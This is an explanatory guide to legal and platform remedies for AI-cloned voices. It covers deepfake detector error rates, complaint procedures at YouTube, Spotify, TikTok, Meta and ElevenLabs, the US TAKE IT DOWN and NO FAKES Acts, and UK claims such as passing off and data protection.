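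*What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026) reports that heavy compression badly affected all three detectors it examined, which is another reason to save the best copy available. Watermarks, hidden signals that some companies add to AI audio, can make a detector mistake real speech for fake. In *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026), researchers added a watermark to 100 clips of real English speech, and a commercial detector's false alarms rose from about 4% to 13%.

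Even a good detector can be misleading when fakes are rare. Imagine that a website scans 1,000 clips, of which 20 are clones. Its detector catches 95% of clones and wrongly flags 5% of real clips:

- It flags 19 of the 20 clones.
- It also flags 49 of the 980 real clips.
- Only 19 of its 68 flags are right, or 28%.

The detector is still useful here, since only one of the 932 clips it passes is a clone. But a website that automatically deleted everything the detector flagged would remove more than two real clips for every clone. Unaided listeners would do far worse. At the error rates in Barrington's second test, they would flag about 12 clones and 319 real clips, so fewer than 4% of their flags would be right.

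A detector's flags are more reliable on clips that people have reported, because people rarely report their own real speech as fake. If half of 1,000 reported clips were clones, the same detector would flag 475 clones and 25 real clips, so 95% of its flags would be right. The teacher can reasonably attach a detector's result to her complaint, but she still needs a sample of her own voice because the result won't show whose voice the clip copies.

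### How five companies handle voice complaints

The right form depends on where the clip is and what the uploader has done with it. The table compares four platforms and ElevenLabs, which may have supplied the clone.

| Company | Does the rule cover a voice without a face? | Who can complain? | What should they provide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Yes, if others can recognize the person | The person, a parent or guardian, or a legal representative, with a few exceptions | Links, timestamps, an explanation and ideally a link to the real voice |
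| Spotify | Yes, for musicians and podcast creators | The artist or creator, or a representative for music | A claim on its legal form, under the right report type |
| TikTok | Yes in advertisements, less clearly elsewhere | Any user can report a video | The video and the type of violation |
| Meta | It has no clear route for audio alone | Any user can report a post | The post, with more detail on some special forms |
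| ElevenLabs | Yes | Anyone who believes the service used their voice without consent | An "Unauthorized Use of Voice" report |

**YouTube** has the clearest procedure for ordinary people. Its *Privacy Guidelines* cover audio that makes a person seem to say something they didn't, and they apply worldwide, even where the video is legal. The person doesn't need to be famous or have a trademark. YouTube won't accept a complaint from a coworker or on behalf of a company, so Swift or her legal representative would have to file any complaint about her voice, and couldn't file it in the name of TAS Rights Management.

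The main obstacle is that the person must be "uniquely identifiable" to others. A voice can help identify someone, but a moderator who has never met the teacher may not recognize her in a video that never names her. YouTube also considers whether the clip is realistic, whether it carries an AI label, whether it is parody or otherwise of public interest, and whether it shows a well-known person endorsing a product. The last factor applies more to Swift's cookware problem than to the teacher's.

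YouTube may give the uploader time to edit or delete the video before reviewing it. Making the video private isn't enough, because the uploader could make it public again. A separate *Impersonation policy* covers channels that use a cloned voice to make it look as if the person owns or approves of the channel.

**Spotify** removes songs that clone an artist's voice without permission, even if the uploader labels the singer as an AI version or leaves the name out. Spotify's *Music that impersonates another artist's voice* explains that the company can't tell whether the artist agreed to a song, so the artist or a representative has to make a claim and choose "Publicity / Likeness" on the form. Some parodies are exempt. Spotify's *Podcast content that impersonates another creator’s likeness* has a similar rule for podcasts, which uses a different report type. The teacher would have a better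 claim on Spotify if she already published her lessons as a podcast, because both rules protect people who make things for an audience.

If a fake song appears on a real musician's profile, the musician can also report it through Spotify's "content mismatch" process, which handles music delivered to the wrong artist. In the announcement reprinted by MyJoyOnline, Spotify promised to shorten the wait for these reviews and to let artists report a mismatch before the song comes out.

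In March 2023, **TikTok's** *Integrity and Authenticity* banned AI media containing the "visual or audio" likeness of any private adult. TikTok (2024) banned it only without the person's permission. A 2025 rewrite used broader language, and MediaPost's *TikTok Takes Clearer Stance Against AI Misinformation* quotes a ban on AI content that is "harmful to individuals". A private person can argue that a clone of her voice is harmful, but the older wording did not require her to.

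TikTok's advertising rule is more specific. *Misleading and false content* prohibits misuse of a public figure's voice and says TikTok will also remove a private person's likeness when it learns that an advertiser has used it without permission. If the betting video is a paid advertisement, the teacher should say so in her complaint.

**Meta**, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the hardest of the five for a voice complaint. Meta's *Report a photo or video that violates your privacy*, for its Meta AI and Vibes apps, covers pictures and video. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* argues that Meta has no rule that treats fabricating a person's likeness without consent as a harm in itself. The teacher would probably have to report the betting video as impersonation or a scam.

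**ElevenLabs** can remove content or close the account of the person making the clips, according to its *Prohibited Use Policy* (updated on 9 October 2026), which also links to its voice report. Its *Safety* page offers a free tool that checks whether its service generated a clip. If the tool finds nothing, the clip could still come from another company.

ElevenLabs says it blocks the cloning of celebrities' and other high-risk voices, which helps Swift more than someone who isn't famous, such as a teacher. It requires technical verification for its professional cloning tool, but the researchers in both listening experiments used its instant tool. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* assessed six companies, including ElevenLabs and Lovo, and found that four failed to take basic steps against unauthorized cloning.

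Other sites can be stricter about proof. SoundCloud's *Reporting privacy violations* requires something other than the voice to identify the person, and a nickname isn't enough. Google's likeness complaint form for its Gemini app accepts only images and videos, so it can't be used to report an audio file.

It is hard to say how often these complaints succeed. YouTube and Spotify promise a review, but their pages give no success rate or deadline for voice complaints. Meta removed 20 million impersonator accounts in 2024, according to TechCrunch's *Facebook makes it easier for creators to report impersonators*, but that figure doesn't show how many copied a voice. ElevenLabs says on its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page that it publishes reports on its moderation, as EU law requires. A British voice-over business says in *How to File a YouTube Takedown if Your Voice Has Been Cloned* that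 it isn't sure how seriously YouTube will take complaints from its industry.

### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

A stronger law applies if the clip contains intimate images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, covers real and AI-generated intimate pictures and videos published without consent. Giella explains that covered platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has enforced this requirement since May 2026.

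The request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a short statement that the person believes in good faith that they didn't consent to its publication. Someone else can send the request on the person's behalf. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. If the platform ignores a valid request, the person can complain to the FTC, which can seek penalties, but the Act doesn't let the person sue the platform.

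The Act doesn't cover a voice on its own. The OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Used Without Consent in Sexually Explicit Content* (2023) describes a voice actor who found an AI version of her voice in a sexually suggestive scene on TikTok in 2023, an experience she called "violating". The 48-hour rule doesn't apply to a scene like that if the pictures don't show a real person, however explicit the voice is. The NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress, would create a takedown system that includes voices.

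The Act also defines intimate images narrowly, generally requiring nudity or sexual conduct. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, examined a reportedly AI-generated, eight-second Instagram video that showed a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. The Act probably doesn't cover a video like that.

The case also shows how ordinary reports fail. Meta's system identified the video the day after it appeared but didn't prioritize it for human review. Two users reported it, and one, a friend of the woman it impersonated, appealed, but nobody at Meta reviewed the post until the friend took the case to the Board. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more* reports that only residents of Texas and Florida could use a special form for intimate deepfakes, and that the Board wants Meta to offer it to everyone. Meta's *How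 to report deepfake intimate imagery* asks people using the Texas form for a link to the content and their contact details.

### Writing the complaint

A good complaint is short and lets a moderator check each point quickly. The teacher might write: "From 0:14 to 0:52, this video uses an AI copy of my voice to advertise a betting app. I never said these words or gave permission. My real voice is at the link below. The description names my school, and two parents have asked me whether I made the video."

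The last sentence is important because it shows that people can identify her. On YouTube, she can put the link to her real voice in the box provided. A moderator will find the comparison easier if she chooses a recording where she speaks at a similar pace to the clone. If she has the original clip that the uploader probably cloned, she should mention it, but she doesn't need to explain how the software works.

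She should use her legal name and be honest about anything she is unsure of. YouTube's *Report a privacy issue* warns that a false report can lead YouTube to remove the complainant's channel. It also says YouTube will send the uploader only the links and timestamps, not her name. A copyright notice is less private, because the platform may pass her name and contact details to the uploader.

YouTube sends an email with a tracking number, and she has to confirm her address to avoid delays. YouTube's form takes up to five links, so a clone that has spread widely may need several reports. She should keep a dated copy of each report.

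### When the complaint fails

If the platform refuses, she should find out which requirement she missed before trying again. A moderator who couldn't identify her may change their mind after seeing messages from parents who recognized the voice. If the platform decided the video was parody, more evidence about her voice won't help, and she should instead explain why viewers believe it's real.

She can complain to the cloning company at the same time. ElevenLabs accepts reports of illegal content under EU law from people who aren't logged in, and a copy of its EU page from 2025 gives EU users six months to appeal. She should ask the company to delete the voice from every account as well as from public view. By the time the Rights Alliance (2024), a Danish group that acts for rights holders, reported clones of the video game actor David Bateson, 7,500 people had used one of them. A voice removed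 from the public library could stay in users' private libraries for up to two years, so the group had Bateson's voice removed from both.

On Meta's platforms, she can appeal and then ask the Oversight Board to take the case, but it accepts very few. A lawyer's letter may get more attention, particularly if it names a state law that clearly covers voices. A court order is stronger than a letter, and YouTube's form has a place to declare one. If the uploader is demanding money or using the clone in a scam call, she should go to the police without waiting for the platform.

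The same clip may come back under another account. Her saved file and the text of her successful complaint will make the next report much quicker, but she will still have to find the new copy and send a new link.

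## The federal voice right proposed in the NO FAKES Act

The teacher's complaint would be simpler if Congress passed the NO FAKES Act, which would give everyone a federal right over computer-made copies of their voice and appearance. Platforms would have a strong legal reason to act on her notice, and she could sue wherever she lives, whether or not she is famous. A Senate committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, but Senator Ted Cruz has blocked it twice since then, and it will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

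The NO FAKES Act (S. 4591) is short for the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) is the version the committee reported to the full Senate on 24 June. The document is easy to misread because it prints the original bill before the committee's replacement, which is the only text that now counts.

### Who would have the right

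The bill would give the right to every individual, which it defines as "a human being, living or dead". Nobody would need a career, a trademark or a public reputation. The definition has no citizenship test, so a British voice actor could probably use the right against an American website, although supporters usually describe it as a right for Americans.

The right covers digital replicas, which the bill defines as new, computer-generated and highly realistic representations that are "readily identifiable" as a particular person's voice or likeness. The replica must present a performance the person never gave, or a real one whose fundamental character has been changed. Remixes, samples and remasters don't count if the copyright owner authorized them. A human singer's imitation doesn't count either because it isn't computer-generated, so Bette Midler and Tom Waits would still have needed California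 law to sue over ads that used singers hired to imitate them.

The bill leaves open who has to find the voice identifiable, so the teacher would again depend on evidence from people who know her.

She would also be less protected than Swift against coincidental resemblances. A company that generates a narrator who sounds like her isn't liable if the resemblance is purely coincidental and she either has no public recognition or has a voice without commercial value. The company couldn't use this defense if the narrator sounded like Swift. Proof that somebody had downloaded her lessons would therefore matter even more under the Act.

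### What the bill would prohibit

The bill would mainly ban making an unauthorized replica available to the public. The ban would apply even if no one is selling anything, so it would cover many of the humiliating or political fakes that trademark law misses. Donaldson (2026) writes in a summary for the law firm Holland & Knight that people would be liable if they "produce or distribute" a replica, but the bill's text is narrower. A pupil who cloned the teacher's voice and kept the recording to himself wouldn't violate it, though he might if he posted the recording online.

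The other ban covers a product or service if its main purpose is to copy specific people without permission, if it has little other commercial use, or if its seller promotes it for such copying. An app advertised as an unauthorized Taylor Swift voice generator is an obvious example, unlike a general cloning service, whose maker the bill expressly protects from liability for what users publish.

The Act would be harder to apply to Lovo, the company that sold the actor Paul Lehrman's voice as "Kyle Snow". Lovo could argue that it never offered to copy a "specifically identified" person, because it hid his name. Lehrman would have a simpler claim over any sample of the cloned voice that Lovo played to the public, because the sample itself would be a replica.

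Under both bans, an uploader or advertiser is liable only if they knew the replica was unauthorized or deliberately avoided finding out. An advertiser who bought a clone in good faith can escape liability by withdrawing the advertisement as soon as feasible after learning it was unauthorized. A platform normally becomes liable for a user's upload only after it receives a proper notice or a court order.

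### Whether it reaches a private phone call

If a scammer phoned the teacher's father and used her cloned voice to ask for money, the voice could be a digital replica, because the definition includes voices in a "transmission". But the ban may not cover a private call, because it applies to the "public display, distribution, transmission, or communication" of a replica, or to "otherwise making" one "available to the public".

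Her lawyer could argue that "public" describes only the display, so the ban would also cover private transmissions. The word "otherwise" makes this reading unlikely, since it implies that everything earlier in the list is also a way of reaching the public. A court would probably decide that the bill doesn't cover a call to one person. A recorded message that an automatic dialer plays to 10,000 households would be more likely to count as public.

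The sponsors present the bill partly as a measure against fraud. Senator Marsha Blackburn, the leading Republican sponsor, said in her office's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026) that AI shouldn't give scammers "a free pass" to exploit people's voices. The bill would help against a fake investment advertisement on a social network. For the scam call to the father, the ban on tools might be more useful than the main ban, but only if the scammer's software was built or advertised to copy specific people.

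### Uses it would still allow

News, public affairs and sports coverage can use a replica that is relevant to the story. Documentaries and biographical works can too, even partly fictional ones, as long as they don't give the false impression that the person took part. The bill also allows replicas in genuine commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, as well as fleeting or negligible uses. None of these exceptions applies to sexually explicit replicas.

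Labelling a voice clone as AI-generated would not be a defense under the NO FAKES Act. An amateur songwriter who posted a clearly labelled song in Swift's cloned voice would probably defeat a trademark claim but would probably lose under the bill, unless the song was parody or commentary. A comedian whose sketch shows a fake Swift selling a fourteenth edition of the same album would have a good argument that it is satire.

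The bill separately exempts nonprofit libraries and archives, as well as accredited nonprofit schools acting without any commercial purpose and those schools' employees when they are doing their jobs. If the teacher's own school cloned her voice to narrate free lessons for absent pupils, she might have no claim under the bill and would have to rely on her employment contract or state law.

### From the notice to the lawsuit

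If the bill were in force and the teacher found the video in which her voice recommends a betting app, she would send a notice to the platform's designated agent, whose contact details appear in a public directory kept by the Copyright Office. The notice would identify her and the video, and include her signature and contact details.

She must also state that she believes in good faith that the replica is unauthorized and that none of the exclusions for satire, news and similar uses applies. This is easy for a betting advertisement, but a video making fun of her teaching would take more thought, because failing to consider in good faith whether an exclusion applies counts as a knowing falsehood. A false notice could cost her $25,000 or more, five times the minimum an individual uploader would owe her for one video.

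To keep its safe harbor, the platform would have to remove the video as soon as it feasibly can and promptly tell both sides. The bill sets no fixed deadline like the 48 hours for intimate images, but platforms would face much more legal pressure than under the voluntary complaint forms they offer now.

A site that consists mainly of user uploads must also remove later copies that match the video's digital fingerprint, an identifier computed from the file. This would save the teacher some repeat complaints, but perhaps not many. The platform chooses the matching technique, and one technique the bill allows, a cryptographic hash, gives a completely different result if somebody trims a second from the video. The duty also covers only copies uploaded after the platform has processed her notice, so she should list every copy already online in that notice.

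The uploader can answer with a counter-notice. It takes far more effort than the notice did:

- The uploader must sign it by hand in the presence of a notary, an official who witnesses signatures.
- They must explain, under penalty of perjury, why the removal was a mistake.
- They must give their address, telephone number and email address.
- They must accept that she can sue them in a US federal court.

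A platform that receives a valid counter-notice can choose whether to restore the video. If it does, it must first send the teacher a copy of the counter-notice and wait at least 14 days after receiving it. If she sues, the platform must keep the video down. The copyright procedure pushes platforms to restore material, but under the NO FAKES procedure a comedian could complete all the paperwork for a lawful sketch and never get it restored.

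An advertiser for an illegal betting app probably won't respond if doing so requires a notary. If the uploader doesn't respond, the teacher can ask the clerk of any federal district court for a subpoena requiring the platform to disclose information that identifies the uploader. She submits her notice, a draft subpoena and a sworn statement that she will use the information only to protect her rights under the Act. If the papers are in order, the clerk must issue the subpoena without a judge first ruling on the merits of her claim. The platform can disclose only what it has, which may be a false name and a disposable email address.

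If she finds a real defendant, she has three years to sue from the date she discovered the violation or should have discovered it. New York allows only one year from publication.

### What the uploader and the platform would owe

The bill sets minimum awards, so the teacher wouldn't have to prove what her voice was worth. The amount depends on who broke the rules.

| Who is liable | Minimum award | Example |
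|---|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work | Three different videos: $15,000 |
| A company that isn't an online service | $25,000 per work | Three different advertisements: $75,000 |
| A platform that made a good-faith effort to follow the procedure | $25,000 per work | One video: $25,000 |
| A platform that made no such effort | $5,000 per copy, display or transmission, up to $750,000 per work | One video transmitted 150 times: $750,000 |

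Individuals would owe damages for each work. Someone who posted three different fake videos would owe at least $15,000, even if hardly anyone watched them. Someone who posted the same video on three sites would probably owe $5,000, because it is still one work. The claimant could instead recover her actual losses plus the defendant's profits if the total is higher, and the court could add punitive damages for deliberate violations.

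A claimant who wins also recovers reasonable legal fees, and one who loses pays the other side's fees only if the court finds she didn't sue in good faith. This is better for the teacher than California's publicity statute, under which the loser pays. A lawyer might well take her case if the betting company had offices and money in the United States.

### Signing the right away

The bill treats the right as property. A living person can't sell it outright, and the committee added a rule that creditors can't take it in bankruptcy. But a person can license it, giving someone permission, even exclusive permission, to use the replica. An adult's license can last no more than ten years. It must be in writing, be signed by the adult personally and describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms. The original bill would have let a representative sign for an adult, but the committee removed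 that option.

A license for someone under 18 can last at most five years, ends on their eighteenth birthday and needs a court's approval. Union agreements that deal with digital replicas can set different terms for adults and minors.

Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, worries that companies will obtain licenses through the terms people accept when they install an app, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *NO FAKES Act Passes Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously* (2026). The concern is reasonable because American law has long accepted electronic signatures and many people click "agree" without reading. A company would still need to describe the uses, so a vague sentence about "all purposes" should fail, but a precise one on page 30 of the terms might succeed. Under the bill, unlike California's rules for performers' contracts, the validity of an individual license doesn't depend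 on whether a lawyer or union was involved.

The ten-year limit also gives only partial protection. The parties can sign another license when the first one ends, and recordings made under the old license can stay in circulation on the terms the person agreed to. If the teacher let a publisher use her cloned voice in a maths course, the publisher could probably keep selling that course in year eleven, but it would need a new license to make another one with her voice.

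Even so, these rules would have helped Lehrman. He never signed anything that described a clone, so Lovo would have struggled to claim a valid license. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supports the proposal, and its members have particular reason to be comfortable with licensing because their union can negotiate the terms.

### After death

The right passes to a person's heirs and lasts for ten years after death. They can renew it for five years at a time if they have made active, authorized public use of the voice or likeness during the two years before each renewal. The right ends no later than 70 years after death.

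The committee made renewal much easier for musicians' families. Keeping a recording on sale now counts as active use if the person's voice is readily identifiable in it. The teacher's family could benefit too if her recorded lessons were still on sale. Otherwise, their right would probably end after ten years.

The right would also cover people who died before the bill passed. Elvis Presley died in August 1977, so his heirs could hold the right until August 2047 if they registered it soon after the law took effect and kept renewing it. Until then, anyone who wanted to clone his voice for a new song would need their permission.

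### Which state laws would survive

The bill would override state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, a term it doesn't define but which presumably includes songs and films. It makes a large exception for any state law or court-made rule about replicas that was in place on 2 January 2025. The main protections in Tennessee, New York, California and Illinois would therefore remain. Illinois narrowly qualifies because its rules on AI copies took effect on 1 January 2025.

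States could also keep passing laws about sexually explicit replicas and election fakes, but they would have less room to create new rights over cloned voices in songs, films and other expressive works. If a state had not created such rights by the cutoff date, its residents would mostly depend on the federal right for those works. An ordinary product advertisement may not be an expressive work, in which case a state could still regulate it.

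### How the bill stalled

Senators first published a draft of the act in 2023 and introduced bills in 2024 and 2025, none of which passed. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) therefore counts the version of 20 May 2026 as the fourth. That version began with eight Democratic and eight Republican Senate sponsors. The sponsors of the House version are Representatives María Elvira Salazar, a Republican, and Madeleine Dean, a Democrat, according to *Rep. Salazar's NO FAKES Act Advances Out of Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), from Salazar's office.

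The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously by voice vote on 18 June, although several senators had reservations. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026) reports that Republicans Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt raised free speech concerns, while Democrat Alex Padilla pointed to the obligations on platforms.

Blackburn then negotiated with the White House over a package that would combine the bill with child safety rules and limits on some state AI laws, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax. The negotiations failed. Cruz had told President Trump that the package had no realistic chance in the Senate, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which relies on reporting by Politico.

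On 30 September, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the NO FAKES Act by unanimous consent, which avoids a formal vote but fails if any senator objects. Cruz objected, though he offered to work with her on the text. Senator Chris Coons, the leading Democratic sponsor, replied that this was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Cruz objected again on 17 November.

His objections blocked the shortcut, but Senate leaders could still schedule a debate and a vote on the bill. That takes time, and opponents can usually force supporters to find 60 votes. No report of a later vote had appeared by early December.

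### The free speech dispute

Cruz worries most about satire and politics. On the Senate floor, he asked whether the bill could cover AI images like those Trump shares online, or jokes from the satirical website The Onion. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, also opposes the bill. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) makes a similar argument in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News*. The EFF signed a letter asking the committee not to advance the bill in its current form.

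Supporters answer that the bill already protects these uses. The RIAA, the trade association of American record companies, stresses the bill's express protection for news reporting and satire in *Senate & House Reintroduce Bill to Combat AI Deepfakes*. Blackburn says the bill doesn't threaten free speech at all.

A judge would probably agree with the supporters about most of Cruz's examples. An obvious joke about a politician is satire, and someone who shares a fake without knowing it is fake isn't liable. A fabricated endorsement that its maker presents as genuine would be harder to defend. However, the exclusion applies only if the use is "consistent with the public interest", and judges may disagree about what that means.

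The critics have a stronger argument that the bill would push platforms to remove lawful clips before any court reviews them. A moderator has to decide quickly whether a clip is satire. The platform is safe if it removes the clip, but if it wrongly leaves the clip up, it could owe $25,000 and the other side's legal fees. If it is 95% sure that a clip is lawful, the 5% risk of a $25,000 award is an expected loss of $1,250 before legal fees. That is more than most clips earn, so a platform that considered only money would delete nearly all of them.

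The bill limits a platform's liability to actual damages if the platform reasonably believes that a clip isn't a digital replica. But a realistic clone in a parody is still a digital replica, so a platform that keeps one online because it believes the parody is lawful doesn't get this limit if a court disagrees.

The RIAA says the counter-notice protects speech, and the penalty for false notices should discourage some abuse. But neither would help much late in an election campaign. If a politician got a satirical video removed ten days before the vote, even a perfect counter-notice couldn't restore it in time. An anonymous critic would also have to reveal their name and address to the person they had mocked. Requiring restoration and letting a judge review subpoenas would answer much of this criticism without weakening the teacher's claim against the betting company.

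The EFF's *Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026) raises a different objection, that the bill adds another layer of internet censorship and misses the real privacy harms of AI replicas. The phone call to the teacher's father supports the objection about privacy, since the bill probably doesn't cover it. But a private person whose voice appears in a humiliating public video has also suffered a privacy harm, and the bill would give her a claim that she lacks in many states. Coons makes this point in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, saying that nobody should have to worry about a stolen voice, "Whether they’re Tom Hanks or an 8th grader in Wilmington".

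### Who would carry the burden

Platforms would not be able to use Section 230 of the Communications Act as a defense against claims under the NO FAKES Act. Section 230 generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, but it has an exception for intellectual property law, and the NO FAKES Act is, by its own terms, an intellectual property law. This is one practical reason to treat the right as property, whether or not one believes that people own their voices.

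The sponsors have also limited the burden on platforms, which would not have to monitor uploads except to detect copies of material they have already removed. The RIAA argues that the safe harbor would also reduce litigation.

Large platforms can manage this because they already process copyright notices and match uploads automatically. A volunteer who runs a small audio-sharing forum would find it harder, and the bill has no exemption for small sites. If the volunteer doesn't register an agent within 90 days, a court will presume the site made no good-faith effort to comply. One clip played 150 times could then lead to a claim for $750,000, while a large company that followed the procedure but made a mistake might owe $25,000. The volunteer could argue that no valid notice ever arrived, but the claimant would say that failing to register an agent was a way of avoiding one.

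Some technology companies support the proposal. IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026) lists OpenAI among the supporters of the earlier Senate bill, along with Disney, Warner Music, Universal Music and SAG-AFTRA. S&P Global (2026) reports that the coalition behind the 2026 version includes Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms. The bill benefits companies that make general AI tools because it protects them from liability for clips their users make.

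A record company with an exclusive contract could also sue over a clone of its artist's voice, even if the artist didn't want to bring the case herself. Mitch Glazier, who heads the industry's trade association, cites a finding that 92% of consumers worry about the effects of deepfakes (IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026)), but that doesn't mean they support this bill. A list of the bill's supporters in Capitol Releases (2026) includes groups outside entertainment, such as the American Medical Association and RAINN, an organization that works against sexual violence.

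### What happens in January 2027

The current Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed expires. If the NO FAKES Act hasn't passed by then, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it under a new number, and the committee's vote in June wouldn't carry over. They could reuse the text, but at least two of the original sponsors, Thom Tillis and Dick Durbin, are retiring from the Senate.

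To pass the bill before then, its supporters would need to win over Cruz, find time for a full debate, or attach it to a larger bill that Congress has to pass. The House would also have to approve the same text. Tech Jacks Solutions noted in June that no House committee had yet worked on the House version.

Even if the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, it wouldn't take effect until 29 June 2027. Until then, the teacher would have to keep using the platforms' own forms and whatever law her state provides.

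## Claims over a cloned voice in the United Kingdom

UK law gives people no general right to own their voice, as Edina Harbinja and Andres Guadamuz told TechRadar, so nobody in Britain can sue just because someone has copied their voice. Harbinja lists "patchwork protections" that might help: passing off, performers' rights, data protection, misuse of private information, defamation, contract and sometimes trademarks. Guadamuz thinks only the most egregious clones could lead to legal action.

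He is probably right about anonymous uploaders. But a British company that clones someone's voice for an advertisement has to obey data protection law, which covers people whether or not they are famous. The other claims mostly suit celebrities, working performers, or people whose clone says something damaging. The rules below apply in England and Wales. Scotland and Northern Ireland differ on some points, particularly defamation.

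In Britain, as in the United States, the protection of a registered voice clip is limited because it depends on the words spoken, according to the UK Government's *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence* (March 2026).

### Passing off

A claimant in passing off must prove goodwill, a misrepresentation likely to mislead customers, and resulting damage. The best guide to false endorsement is *Irvine v Talksport*, which involved a doctored photograph of a racing driver.

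In 1999 the station then called Talk Radio wanted to promote its Formula One coverage. It bought a photograph of the driver Eddie Irvine holding a mobile phone, replaced the phone with a radio bearing the station's name, and sent the picture to about a thousand people in advertising. Irvine had not agreed to endorse the station. In 2002 a judge ruled for him because he had a significant reputation and a good part of the audience would think he had given his approval. The judge awarded £2,000 as a reasonable fee. The Court of Appeal raised this to £25,000 the following year because Irvine had shown that he wouldn't have endorsed the station for less.

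A voice clone in an advertisement does much the same thing with sound, so Swift would have a good claim against a British saucepan company that used one. She would be unlikely to win punitive damages on the scale of the $2 million awarded to Tom Waits, because English courts usually start from the fee the celebrity would have charged.

The UK has little law on voices. In 1959 the actor Alastair Sim tried to stop Heinz from showing television commercials in which another actor imitated his voice. The courts refused to halt the commercials before trial and left open whether imitating a voice could be passing off. The UK Government notes that no court has yet tested a passing-off claim against a digital replica, and that a song labelled as AI-generated might not involve the misrepresentation that passing off requires.

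For most people, the main obstacle is the need for goodwill, which requires some kind of business but not national fame. A tutor with a few hundred paying families might have enough, unlike a teacher who only works for a school.

### Performers' rights and contracts

Performers' rights cover live plays, music, readings of literary works and variety acts, regardless of the performer's reputation. They let the performer control recordings of the performance and copies of those recordings, and they last for at least 50 years.

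Performers' rights fail against most voice clones because the new audio contains no recording of a performance the performer gave. For example, somebody used AI to recreate Stephen Fry's voice for a documentary without his permission. Fry has said the clone was made from his Harry Potter audiobooks. He has performers' rights in those readings, but he never read the documentary's script, so the narration didn't copy a performance of his.

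He would have a better argument about the copying that comes earlier, since anyone who feeds an audiobook into a cloning tool usually copies the recording first. But that copying is hard to prove, and it may have happened abroad. The performer may also have signed the rights away. John Enser, a lawyer at CMS, says in Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) that anyone who clones an actor's voice has probably infringed someone's rights, but that those rights could belong to a film studio.

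Contract claims don't depend on reputation either, but they usually work only against a person or company that made an agreement with the claimant. In 2025 the Scottish voice-over artist Gayanne Potter recognized her voice in Iona, the AI announcer on ScotRail trains. She had made recordings for the technology company ReadSpeaker in 2021 and said she had never agreed to this use, while the company cited its contract with her. Such a dispute depends on the contract's wording. The actors' union Equity told the government that companies were relying on unfavorable terms from before the AI era.

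### Private information and reputation

A claimant does not need to be famous to sue for misuse of private information, but she must show that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy. The court then weighs her privacy against the other side's freedom of expression. The claim could work if someone cloned her voice from private voicemails. It could also work if the clone appeared to reveal an illness, because courts can protect private information even when some of it is false. The claim is weak if the recordings were public and the clone only praises a product.

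A defamation claim requires a statement about the claimant that reaches other people and causes, or is likely to cause, serious harm to her reputation. She needs evidence of that harm and normally has a year to sue. A claimant who isn't famous can succeed if the statement makes people who know her think much worse of her.

Even a friendly advertisement can be defamatory. In 1928 the chocolate maker Fry's published a caricature of Cyril Tolley, a leading amateur golfer, with a bar of its chocolate sticking out of his pocket. Tolley said people would think he had taken money and betrayed his amateur status, and in 1931 the House of Lords agreed that a jury could find this defamatory. An advertisement that used a clone of a teacher's voice to recommend a betting app to her pupils' parents could do similar damage, though one for a calculator probably wouldn't.

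### Data protection

The UK GDPR, adapted from EU law, is Britain's main data protection law. It requires an organization that uses someone's personal data to have a lawful reason and to act fairly and openly. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), publishes guidance on what these terms mean.

A voice recording is personal data if it relates to a living person who is identifiable from it, alone or combined with other information. A lesson video with the teacher's name in the title easily qualifies, even though she made it public. The clone's speech can qualify too, because false information about a person is still personal data. An advertiser using the clone as an unnamed narrator would argue that it doesn't identify anyone.

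The ICO uses the term "biometric data" for data that comes from technical processing of someone's physical or behavioral characteristics and can uniquely identify that person. An ordinary recording doesn't meet that definition. If a bank turns a customer's voice into a template to check who is calling, the template is biometric data. Because the bank uses the template to identify her, it is also "special category" data, which the bank can use only with her explicit consent or on another of a few narrow grounds.

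The special category rules probably don't cover a speaker embedding, because a cloning company uses it to generate speech, not to identify anyone. The same doubt arises under the Illinois biometric law. The claimant should therefore rely on the ordinary data protection rules and treat the biometric argument as an extra.

She can ask an organization to erase her data without paying a fee. She can ask in conversation or in writing, though an email is easier to prove. She might write: "Please erase all recordings of my voice, any voice profile or clone made from them, and the advertisement that uses it. I did not consent to this use, and I object to it."

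The organization normally has one month to respond, or three if the request is complex. It must erase the data if, for example, it used the data unlawfully or she objects and it has no overriding reason to continue. It can refuse if it needs the data for freedom of expression or to defend a legal claim. If it refuses, she can complain to the organization and to the ICO, or go to court. The ICO can order the organization to comply, but only a court can award compensation, including for distress.

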